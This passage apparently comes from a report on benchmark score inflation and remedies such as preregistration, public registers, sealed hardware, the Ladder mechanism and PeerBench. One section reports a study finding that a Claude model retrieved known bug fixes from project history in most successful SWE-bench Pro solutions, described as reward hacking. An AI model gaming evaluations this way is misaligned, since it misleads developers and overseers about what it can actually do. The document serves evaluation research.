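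*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found that ability estimates from its public and private parts agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 model configurations. No model stood out as unusually good on the public part. This is good evidence against inflation on that benchmark, but weaker evidence about older benchmarks, whose questions have been available for years and may have entered far more training data.

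A held-out set also needs to be large. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, which had only 48 private problems, Epoch AI found that even a 30-point gap in GPT-5.4 Pro's results was not statistically significant.

### Independent reruns

An independent tester can expose a lucky run or an unusually favourable setting by testing the model on the published items with settings that the developer did not choose. In Epoch AI's rerun of FrontierMath, for example, o3 scored less than half of what OpenAI had advertised.

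A lower score in a rerun may also mean that the tester gave the model too little computing. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance across a range of computing budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. If a developer's score appears only at the high end of that range, it was real but required a lot of computing. If it appears nowhere in the range, luck, other settings or a different version of the model are more likely explanations.

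Independent testers can also fill in results that a developer left out. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, ran seven models from American and Chinese developers on a common set of benchmarks. Some of its results show how much the choice of benchmark matters.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
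| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 56.2% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 40.0% |

Kimi's developer could have reported only MMLU-Pro and appeared to match both American models, while OpenAI could have reported only Cybench and shown a lead of more than 26 points. Comparing either report with CAISI's full table would have exposed the selection. CAISI also chooses which benchmarks to include, but it has no model of its own to promote.

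Many results from one tester are less informative than the same number from several testers, because results from one tester share its methods and mistakes. In Costa's sample of the public record, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from the evaluation group METR. By a standard measure of concentration, the sample was as concentrated as if it had come from fewer than two equally large sources.

#### Scoring old answers again

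If the models' answers are public, researchers can score them again without running the models. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It first generated tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests did not cover. It then produced plausible but faulty repairs that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submitted repairs.

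The five leading systems lost 14.56 points on average. All 30 systems in the comparison changed rank, with the leader falling to fifth and the second-place system rising to first. Some reordering is unsurprising, since small changes can reorder systems with similar scores. The size of the average drop suggests that the original tests had accepted a lot of incomplete work, although the new tests may also have rejected some correct repairs.

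Rescoring the submitted answers under a different rule leaves the answers themselves unchanged, so, unlike with the other checks, neither luck nor the settings of the original run can explain a change in the score. Rescoring cannot show how many other answers a developer discarded before submitting these.

### What private records add

Test logs show how a model reached its answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to inspect logs from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed. The agent found that in 63% of its successful solutions, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

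Scores fell sharply when the testers hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access. Jain works for Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, and so has an interest in the results. But the fall in scores independently supports the agent's reading of the logs. In a published percentage, copied and original repairs would both have counted as successes.

Logs can also show that a model may have solved a problem in an unintended way. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that it had found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the paper was a useful skill, but a different one from the mathematics the author meant to test.

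For best-of-N selection, the most useful private record is a list of every version the developer tested and every score. Readers can use that list to correct the published score for luck. For tilted items, the equivalent record is the maintainer's candidate pool, with the models' answers to both the kept and the rejected items.

A developer's records of its test results help reveal cherry-picking only if they are complete. A developer that hid 19 scores from its announcement could also leave them out of a list it published later. Outsiders can check the list more easily if the developer stated in advance which tests it would run.

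### Epoch AI's test across benchmarks

Another approach is to look for distortion across the whole industry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks. It assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between zero and 100%. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

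To look for gaming and selective reporting, the researchers compared two groups of benchmarks: nine on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score, and ten on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards so that the two groups would be about equally hard. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, then repeated the analysis with different benchmarks as the fixed point of the scale.

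Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers report, which would raise a score from 50% to 53% on a benchmark with α equal to 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the difference as a sixth of a year of progress, or two months. That is consistent with the faster rate of 0.69 units a year that it estimates for the period after April 2024. At its main estimate of 0.55 units a year, the difference would be about 2.6 months.

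The researchers then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. This probability, the p-value, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the fixed point, and averaged 0.22. The result is therefore consistent with no distortion.

If developers had commonly gained a year's worth of apparent progress through gaming, the two groups of benchmarks should have differed by about half a unit. The observed difference was less than a quarter of that, which weakens the claim that reported benchmarks are badly misleading about overall progress.

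The result is less reassuring about rankings, because a distortion of 0.12 units could easily change which developer appears to be ahead if it favoured some models over others. The ten most capable models in the analysis were within about 0.2 units of one another, and GPT-5 led o3 by only 0.14.

#### What the test could miss

The test is also too imprecise to rule out moderate distortion. If the differences between random splits are roughly normally distributed, the average p-value implies that the true effect would need to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to detect it four times out of five.

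Averaging across developers also makes inflation by a single developer harder to detect. If only one of eight developers inflated its models' apparent capability by 0.5 units, and each developer had the same number of models, the average would rise by only about 0.06 units. That is half the difference the test found, which it could not distinguish from chance.

Withheld scores are harder still to detect. Suppose developer X publishes its good score on a mathematics benchmark and hides its bad score on a coding benchmark, while developer Y does the opposite. Both benchmarks then count as reported. If Epoch AI tests both models on both benchmarks, each developer's hidden bad score will offset its published good one, and the results will show no distortion. If nobody else runs the missing tests, the bad scores never enter the data.

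The researchers' choice of data could also have reduced the effect. They left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, where gaming is most likely to appear. When a model had several scores from different settings, they kept the highest, whether or not a developer had reported it. These choices suit the paper's main purpose, estimating capability, but make it a less sensitive test of cherry-picking. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work, but the code is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

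*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related test that compares benchmarks over time, looking for shifts that would suggest scores on one rose unusually after its release. The test could detect contamination or tuning, but it has the same difficulty with unpublished results.

### Methods from research on publication bias

Medicine and psychology have a similar problem, because researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Statisticians have developed ways to look for signs of unpublished studies in the published ones.

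A funnel plot shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If researchers have withheld small studies with disappointing results, one side of the wide end will have fewer points. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry statistically.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) applied both methods to experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. It found no clear asymmetry in studies of whether the combination beat the better of the two working alone, but possible publication bias in studies of whether the combination beat the person alone. The methods could distinguish the two cases because many experiments had estimated comparable effects with different precision.

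A p-curve uses only statistically significant results, usually those with p-values below 0.05. If the effects are real, very small p-values should be more common than values just under 0.05. If there is no effect and researchers have published only their lucky results, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05.

Benchmark tables lack most of what these methods need.

| Requirement | What a developer's release table offers |
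|---|---|
| Many estimates of the same effect | Usually one score per model on each benchmark, with different benchmarks measuring different skills |
| Studies of different sizes | The same number of items for every model on a benchmark |
| Standard errors or p-values | Often only a percentage |
| Independent studies | Scores from one developer, on benchmarks that overlap |
| A known threshold for publication | No fixed rule, though beating a rival is a likely one |

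*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to save computing in AI systems, notes that funnel plots, a common check for publication bias, need the size of each effect and cannot be used on counts of favourable results. The review instead checked which outcomes each study had reported, and whether journal and conference papers claimed improvements more often than preprints did. A similar check on release tables could show which subjects a developer leaves out, but not how its models scored on them.

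Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses would suit benchmark tables better. A model that is better overall should have more large wins than large losses, but when it scores within a point of a rival, it should win and lose almost equally often. A shortage of narrow losses would suggest that the developer had withheld some.

If a developer hid half of its narrow losses, an analyst would need about 70 narrow results to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if the results were independent. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has 27 rows that include a model from outside OpenAI, and most of the gaps are not narrow. Researchers would have to combine results from many releases. This could show that developers as a group withhold losses, but it would rarely identify a particular developer that does.

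Publication-bias methods are more promising for academic research, where many papers compare a new method with the same baseline. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed research on solving fluid equations with machine learning. It found statistical evidence that negative results were missing, and used a natural experiment in that literature to estimate the effect. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI developers' release tables.

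### How far the argument holds

The sceptical argument is sound for a single published score. A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run cannot choose between 76% and 72.3%, however carefully they study the score. A large set of published results may contain statistical traces of selection, but current release tables are too small and varied for readers to infer much about any one developer from those traces.

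The argument is much weaker for a model that outsiders can test. They can measure its performance on new items, whatever the developer did beforehand, and run any benchmark the developer left out. A customer choosing a model needs little more than these results. However, the testing is expensive, and the corrected score may arrive long after the announcement has influenced buyers and investors.

New tests cannot fully show how earlier results were selected. If a model scores 72.3% on new items after its developer published 76%, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer tested 20 versions or had one lucky run. The abandoned versions are not available to test, so outsiders would need the developer's own records to find out how it chose the score. To find out whether a maintainer biased a benchmark, they would need the rejected items or an independent sample of similar ones.

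## Fixing the rules before the results are known

Outsiders can seldom work out afterwards how a developer or maintainer selected results. Under several remedies, both parties therefore fix their choices before they see any results, or hand part of the process to somebody else. A remedy can help show that a score is authentic (the named model earned it on the named test), that the record is complete (no other scores were held back), or that the maintainer chose the items fairly, but no single remedy does all three.

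| Remedy | Is the score authentic? | Is the record complete? | Were the items fairly chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated commitment to a test plan | No | Only for the tests in that plan | No |
| Public register with no withdrawals | Only if the register's operator runs the tests | For tests that must pass through it | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof or sealed hardware | Yes | No | No |
| Published candidate pool and selection rule | No | No | Yes, if nobody screened the pool first |

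### Committing to a test plan

A commitment is a dated record, made before testing, that fixes what a developer will test and report. The developer can keep its plan secret at first by publishing only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the plan's file with a standard formula. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same hash.

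Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's scores on two benchmarks. It would take these steps:

1. Write a plan that names the exact version of the model, both benchmarks and the test settings. The plan also gives the number of runs, say three, and a reporting rule, such as publishing the average of the three runs on both benchmarks whatever they show.
2. Add a long random number to the plan, so that rivals cannot discover its contents by hashing likely plans until one matches.
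3. Calculate the hash and publish it in a place where an independent party records the date.
4. Run the tests.
5. Publish the plan, the random number and all the promised results. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check that the plan has not changed.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used a similar method to test three language models on invented and outdated laws of physics. Before collecting results, Zhang put the prompts, predictions, pass criteria and scoring scripts for each set of laws in a file, with the file's hash in its header. Software recalculated the hash whenever anyone changed the project and rejected the change if the result didn't match the header. To correct a mistake, Zhang had to create a new, separately labelled version and leave the original in place. This exposes silent edits, although someone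 who controls a project's records could rewrite them all undetected unless an outsider has kept a dated copy.

A dated hash shows that the plan existed by a certain day, but not that testing started later. A developer could test ten versions, write a plan around the best one, publish the hash and then announce the score it already had. The date is useful only if the developer could not have run the test earlier, for example because the maintainer had not yet released the items.

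Even then, a developer can publish a hash of the plan for each of 20 versions, test them all, and later reveal only the plan for the version that scored highest. That plan will be correctly dated and will truthfully describe one test of one version. If the 20 versions are equally good, the score in the earlier 500-item example could still be as much as 3.8 points too high on average. The other 19 hashes look like random text, and nobody can connect them to the developer if it published them under different names.

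### Registers of every test

Readers can correct for selective publication if they know how many tests a developer committed to running. Every planned test could be numbered and listed under the developer's name in a public register, from which developers could not withdraw entries. If a developer missed the deadline for publishing a result, the entry would stay on display without one. A reader who saw that a score came from one of a developer's 20 entries could then ask about the other 19.

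With a register, readers would also know that a test had taken place, so they could treat a missing score as a bad sign. The economic argument for disclosure depends on this knowledge. Arena's current policy does not provide it, because unreleased versions can disappear without a public record.

The register's operator would have to identify developers reliably, since a company could otherwise enter tests through subsidiaries or contractors. A bigger weakness is that the register misses any test a developer can run without it. If the items are public, a developer can test 20 versions on its own computers and register only the winner, whose registered score will still include any advantage from suiting those particular items. The operator can prevent this by keeping the items secret and running every test itself, because the developer then cannot learn a score without creating an entry.

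Many tests would never appear in a register, including the internal safety evaluations that industry practitioners described to Li and colleagues. Earlier research they cite found that companies rarely share such tools. Even a complete register of public benchmarks could omit most of what a developer knows about its model.

### Proving that a model earned its score

Commitments and self-reported registers depend on the developer to state its scores truthfully. Two technologies can verify a score while keeping the model secret.

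#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to benchmarks, where the secret input is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The developer first translates the model's operations into a long list of mathematical constraints and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. It then runs the model on the benchmark as usual. For each output, it makes a proof that a model whose weights have a particular hash produces that output from that input. Finally, it bundles these proofs or combines them into a single proof of the overall score.

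A customer who suspects that the developer has since switched models can ask for a proof of an answer they received. If the hash in that proof differs from the one in the benchmark proof, the models are different. This check would address the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, whose leaderboard version was not the one people could download.

The cost is enormous, even for tiny models.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it |
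|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Part of an image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

A language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates. At about 46 minutes per proof, proving nanoGPT's answers to a 500-question multiple-choice test would take 16 days on one machine if each answer were one token, although several machines could share the work. The key for making the proofs took up 219 gigabytes. An ordinary small language model with 8 billion parameters is 32,000 times as large as nanoGPT, and South and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not yet handle frontier models.

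#### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware is far more practical. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software running inside.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The test runs in an environment that starts from published software and signs a statement both parties can check. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test items and scoring code. The environment decrypts everything, runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model, items and code. The signed record goes into a public log. Customers can later use the model through a similar environment, which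 runs only if the model's hash matches the log.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor without the sealed environment. Token generation was also about 110 times slower.

The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which probably contributed to its lower MMLU score of 51.4%, compared with 58.9% on the graphics processor. The signed score was for the compressed model, so a reader interested in the full model could use it only as an approximation.

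Graphics processors with a sealed mode remove most of the overhead. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) measured three ways of testing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a language benchmark.

| Method | Time per item | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graphics processor | 0.0530 seconds | A third party that holds the model and items |
| Sealed graphics processor | 0.0535 seconds | The hardware's makers |
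| Joint calculation on encrypted data | 12.3 seconds | Neither party with the other's data, if both follow the protocol |

Sealing the processor added about 1% to the running time. The purely cryptographic method took about 230 times as long as the ordinary test, and the two parties' computers exchanged roughly 199,000 gigabytes of data to process 5,153 items.

A flaw in sealed hardware could expose both the model and the items, or let someone forge a result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which result to trust. That makes a forged result easier to spot, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model and the items.

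Neither technology shows how many other versions the developer tried. A developer could obtain certificates for 20 versions and publish only the best, and the certified score would owe as much to luck as an uncertified one. Combining sealed hardware with a register would solve this if the items were available only inside the sealed environment and every result went straight into the public log.

### The Ladder mechanism

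A leaderboard can also limit what developers learn from repeated tests. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied competitions like those run by the company Kaggle, where contestants submit predictions for data with secret labels. Kaggle shows a public score after each submission, and a team can exploit those scores to learn about the labels.

Suppose a benchmark has 4,000 secret labels, each equally likely to be yes or no. A team submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label. Each set it keeps matches slightly more than half the labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined guesses would reach a public score of about 55% after 200 submissions and 61% after 1,000, but they would score 50% on new data. Picking the best of 1,000 random guesses would give only about 52.6%,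 so most of the inflation comes from using the scores to choose which guesses to combine.

The Ladder announces a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the margin. If the margin is one point and the previous best is 70%, a submission that scores 70.8% is still shown as 70%, while one that scores 71.4% is shown as 71%. The team therefore cannot tell which of its small changes helped.

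Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n labels, their method keeps the error in the best announced score to at most the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), however the team chooses its submissions. Under Kaggle's usual method, the majority-vote attack produces an error on the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster as k increases. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

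In simulated attacks on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error was no greater than luck alone would produce in the best of that many guesses. Blum and Hardt also rescored the 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, using a form of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences near the top were not statistically significant. Using the Ladder therefore seems to do little harm to an honest competition.

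The Ladder does not remove the luck in best-of-N selection. Apart from rounding, the last score it announces is always within one margin of the highest score submitted. In the earlier example of ten equally good versions tested on the same 500 items, the highest score was about 1.5 points too high on average. With a one-point margin, the announced score would still be between 0.5 and 1.5 points too high on average.

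Teams can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error below ε takes roughly M/ε³ labels when a participant has M accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as much data as one. The Ladder has no effect on tests run outside the leaderboard, and if a benchmark's items and answers are public, developers can run it on their own computers.

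### Showing how the maintainer chose the items

Scores can be authentic and complete even when the benchmark is biased. Li recommends that maintainers state which population of items they drew from and publish a selection rule precise enough for others to reproduce the benchmark. Maintainers who used a panel filter should also name the models and their lines, explain how they treated ties, and keep every model's result on every item.

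Li also asks anyone who compares models on a filtered benchmark to report whether one of those models, or a related model, was on the panel, and whether the answers being scored are the same ones used as votes. Since panel members can lose several points through their own votes, Li would list them separately from other models.

For benchmarks built with a fixed rule, Li wrote a program called ScopeCard that checks whether the stated rule reproduces the released items. Such checks are needed because published sources were enough to determine the construction rule for only three of the ten benchmarks in the earlier audit. The stated rule for WN18, a predecessor of WN18RR, produced results that overlapped with the real benchmark by only 15%. For ogbl-citation2, which tests the prediction of citations between papers, an undocumented requirement of at least six references matched the release perfectly.

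A maintainer can get around these disclosures by screening the pool before publishing it. It could privately test models on 5,000 questions, drop those that favour model B, and present the remaining 1,000 as the candidate pool. This is equivalent to revealing only one of 20 commitments. To prevent it, the maintainer would have to commit to the pool before testing any model on it, then draw the items using random numbers it does not control, such as the results of a later public lottery.

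Some maintainers will still want to filter questions by difficulty. Li describes a study by Zheng and Yang that used models from half of the developers to choose the questions and scored only models from the other half. This prevents a model's own answers from affecting which questions it is scored on, although a related model from another developer may still have some influence.

#### Secret items and spot checks

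Publishing the whole pool at once would expose the items to contamination. A maintainer can instead publish a hash of each item, keep the items secret while the benchmark is in use, and release them when new items replace them. Readers can then confirm that the maintainer did not swap any items after seeing the scores, though they may have to wait a long time for the release.

Rajore and colleagues propose spot checks in the meantime. An auditor picks 100 hashed items at random, and the maintainer reveals only those. If fewer than 95% of all the items are sound, the chance that all 100 pass is less than 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A dishonest maintainer could still show the auditor one set of items and test models on another. Using the same published hashes for both prevents this, and sealed hardware can check the hashes before it runs the test.

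Spot checks are good at finding faulty questions but not at detecting a tilt, because every item in the earlier tilted benchmark could be flawless. To detect the tilt, an auditor would also need the models' answers to the rejected items.

### PeerBench

Wohnig and colleagues combine many of these ideas in PeerBench, a proposed testing platform with a working prototype. They compare it to a supervised exam and intend it to complement open benchmarks. Contributors from anywhere can write the items and run them on the models.

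A test goes through the following stages:

1. A contributor submits the items and a scoring program, and the platform records a commitment to both.
2. Every registered model answers the items once, and the contributor keeps the answers and calculates the scores.
3. At least three randomly assigned reviewers check small random samples, shown as images to make copying harder, and rate the test from −1 to 2.
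4. The platform gives the test a weight, which determines how much it counts towards each model's overall score.
5. As new tests arrive, the platform retires old ones, starting with any that have zero weight, and publishes their items, answers and reviews.

Contributors and reviewers would put down a deposit, which they could lose for misconduct. If q is the average rating and ρ is the contributor's reputation score, the weight is

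w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)}.

A top-rated test from a newcomer with no reputation has a weight of 1.4. A test that reviewers rate at zero has a weight of 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200 or more, so a well-known contributor's mediocre tests would still affect the ranking.

Wohnig and colleagues identify timing as the main limit. The fairest comparison would test all the models at once on items written before any of them came out, and then discard the items. That requires a constant supply of good new items, makes models from different rounds hard to compare, and forces developers to wait for the next round.

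The prototype therefore prioritises scoring new models immediately. But a developer may already have seen some of the items when the platform tested one of the developer's earlier models, so a new model's first score is only preliminary. The score should become fairer as the platform retires the items that were in use before the model arrived. Wohnig and colleagues also want to run synchronised rounds and label every score with the method that produced it.

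The commitment stops a contributor from changing a test after submitting it, but not from trying items on several models beforehand and submitting the ones that favour a preferred model. Wohnig and colleagues expect disagreements between different contributors' results to expose this. That could work if most contributors are honest and their tests cover similar skills. The reviewers' reputations are a weaker safeguard, because each reviewer's reputation depends on how closely they agree with the consensus. A reviewer who correctly spots a problem everyone else missed would lose reputation.

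### Where practice stood in 2026

Official guidance remained voluntary. NIST took comments on its January draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In a comment titled *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton researchers urged the agency to make reliability an objective of evaluation alongside accuracy.

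Choosing benchmarks to fit a stated objective leaves less room for selective reporting, but readers cannot tell whether a developer made that choice before or after seeing the scores unless the developer publicly committed to it beforehand. The international measurement network's guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) is less helpful to maintainers because it does not cover how to build an evaluation and refers readers to other sources, including AI 800-2, for advice on testing AI agents.

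The US agency has also begun to offer its own tests. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes AITE, a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, starting with image analysis. Participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases accepts only a limited number of models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Because the agency controls the data, it is well placed to record every submission. AITE would become a register like the one described above if the agency also published every result and allowed no withdrawals.

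Laws that require developers to disclose information about a model may not reveal discarded scores. South and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to share technical details, but expect it to be very hard to enforce compliance. A developer could also describe its released model fully without mentioning the versions it abandoned. To reveal best-of-N selection, a law or code would have to require developers to list every evaluation, including those of unreleased versions.

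#### Calls for audit trails

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in an article accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The trail would include how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any hidden requirements in its tests, precautions against leaks, and remaining uncertainty. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

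Even OpenAI's critical reviews of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro fall short of this standard. Ganhotra points out that the company published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate the scores with the broken tasks excluded.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to developers' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for the previous model, without describing the items or testing any rival. Outsiders could not check the score or the choice of questions. But most of the proposed trail concerns item quality, and a developer could supply all of it without disclosing how many versions it had tested.

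#### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers who use language models to analyse data can similarly try different prompts until one gives the result they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers finalise their method using existing models, register it publicly with a list of eligible future models, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released. Researchers cannot adjust the prompt to suit that model's answers if only its developer has access to it when they register the method.

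Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which was presumably none. The second was whether people ate less on the second of two days, when there was no real difference on average. False results did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. The researchers also registered their own experiment in advance, and six of seven false results disappeared on the next eligible model, Grok 4.20.

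The success rate for diets is about what chance would produce. The researchers counted a result as false if a model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, and random guessing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. An unrelated second test would therefore stop about 69% of false results, close to the 73% they observed. Registration seems to have removed the benefit of trying many prompts, leaving only the chance of passing a single test by luck.

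Independent testers could use this method to fix their prompts and settings before a new model comes out. The wait would be short, averaging 14.5 days for the models in the study. The method would not restrain a developer testing its own model, because the developer has access to it long before release.

### Cost, secrecy and private rehearsals

The cost of these remedies varies widely. Publishing a hash is almost free, and a sealed graphics processor adds little to the cost of a test. New secret items are much more expensive because people have to keep writing them. Replacing a fifth of a 500-item benchmark every month would take 1,200 good new items a year. Wohnig and colleagues suggest paying for PeerBench with modest submission fees and public money for academic participants.

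Secrets are harder to keep in a register than in a single commitment. A hash can hide a model's name and the test plan until release, but rivals could still tell from the number of entries how busy a developer was. The operator could hide each developer's entries until that developer released a model, then publish them all together. That would protect unreleased products and still give readers the count they need.

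Readers must also trust whoever holds the secret items. To reduce the risk of bias, Wohnig and colleagues propose a board with rotating members from several institutions, published summaries of each test's topics and difficulty, and the release of every item after use. These measures would help, but topic summaries would probably miss a bias like the one in the earlier example, because it need not change the mix of subjects.

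Developers also have a legitimate need for fast feedback. They may test hundreds of versions while building a model, and publishing an entry for each one would slow them down and give customers little information. Wohnig and colleagues would let developers practise freely on retired items and take a final test on new ones. A developer could choose which version to submit however it liked, as long as it took the final test only once and published the score, whatever it was.

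This arrangement fails if the developer can test versions on copies of the final items beforehand, and even a partial leak would help. Suppose a developer obtains half of the secret items, tests its versions on them and enters the one that scores highest. If luck comes only from which items happen to suit each version, the developer will get about 71% (1/√2) of the lucky gain that the full set would have given it. The share is more than half because scores vary more on fewer items, which partly makes up for the items the developer has not seen.

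Developers can still tune a model narrowly to one kind of task by rehearsing on items similar to those in the final test. The final score will be genuine rather than lucky, and a register may show only one attempt. The maintainer would have to vary the kinds of task as well as replace old items, because the tuned model will also do well on new items of the same kind.
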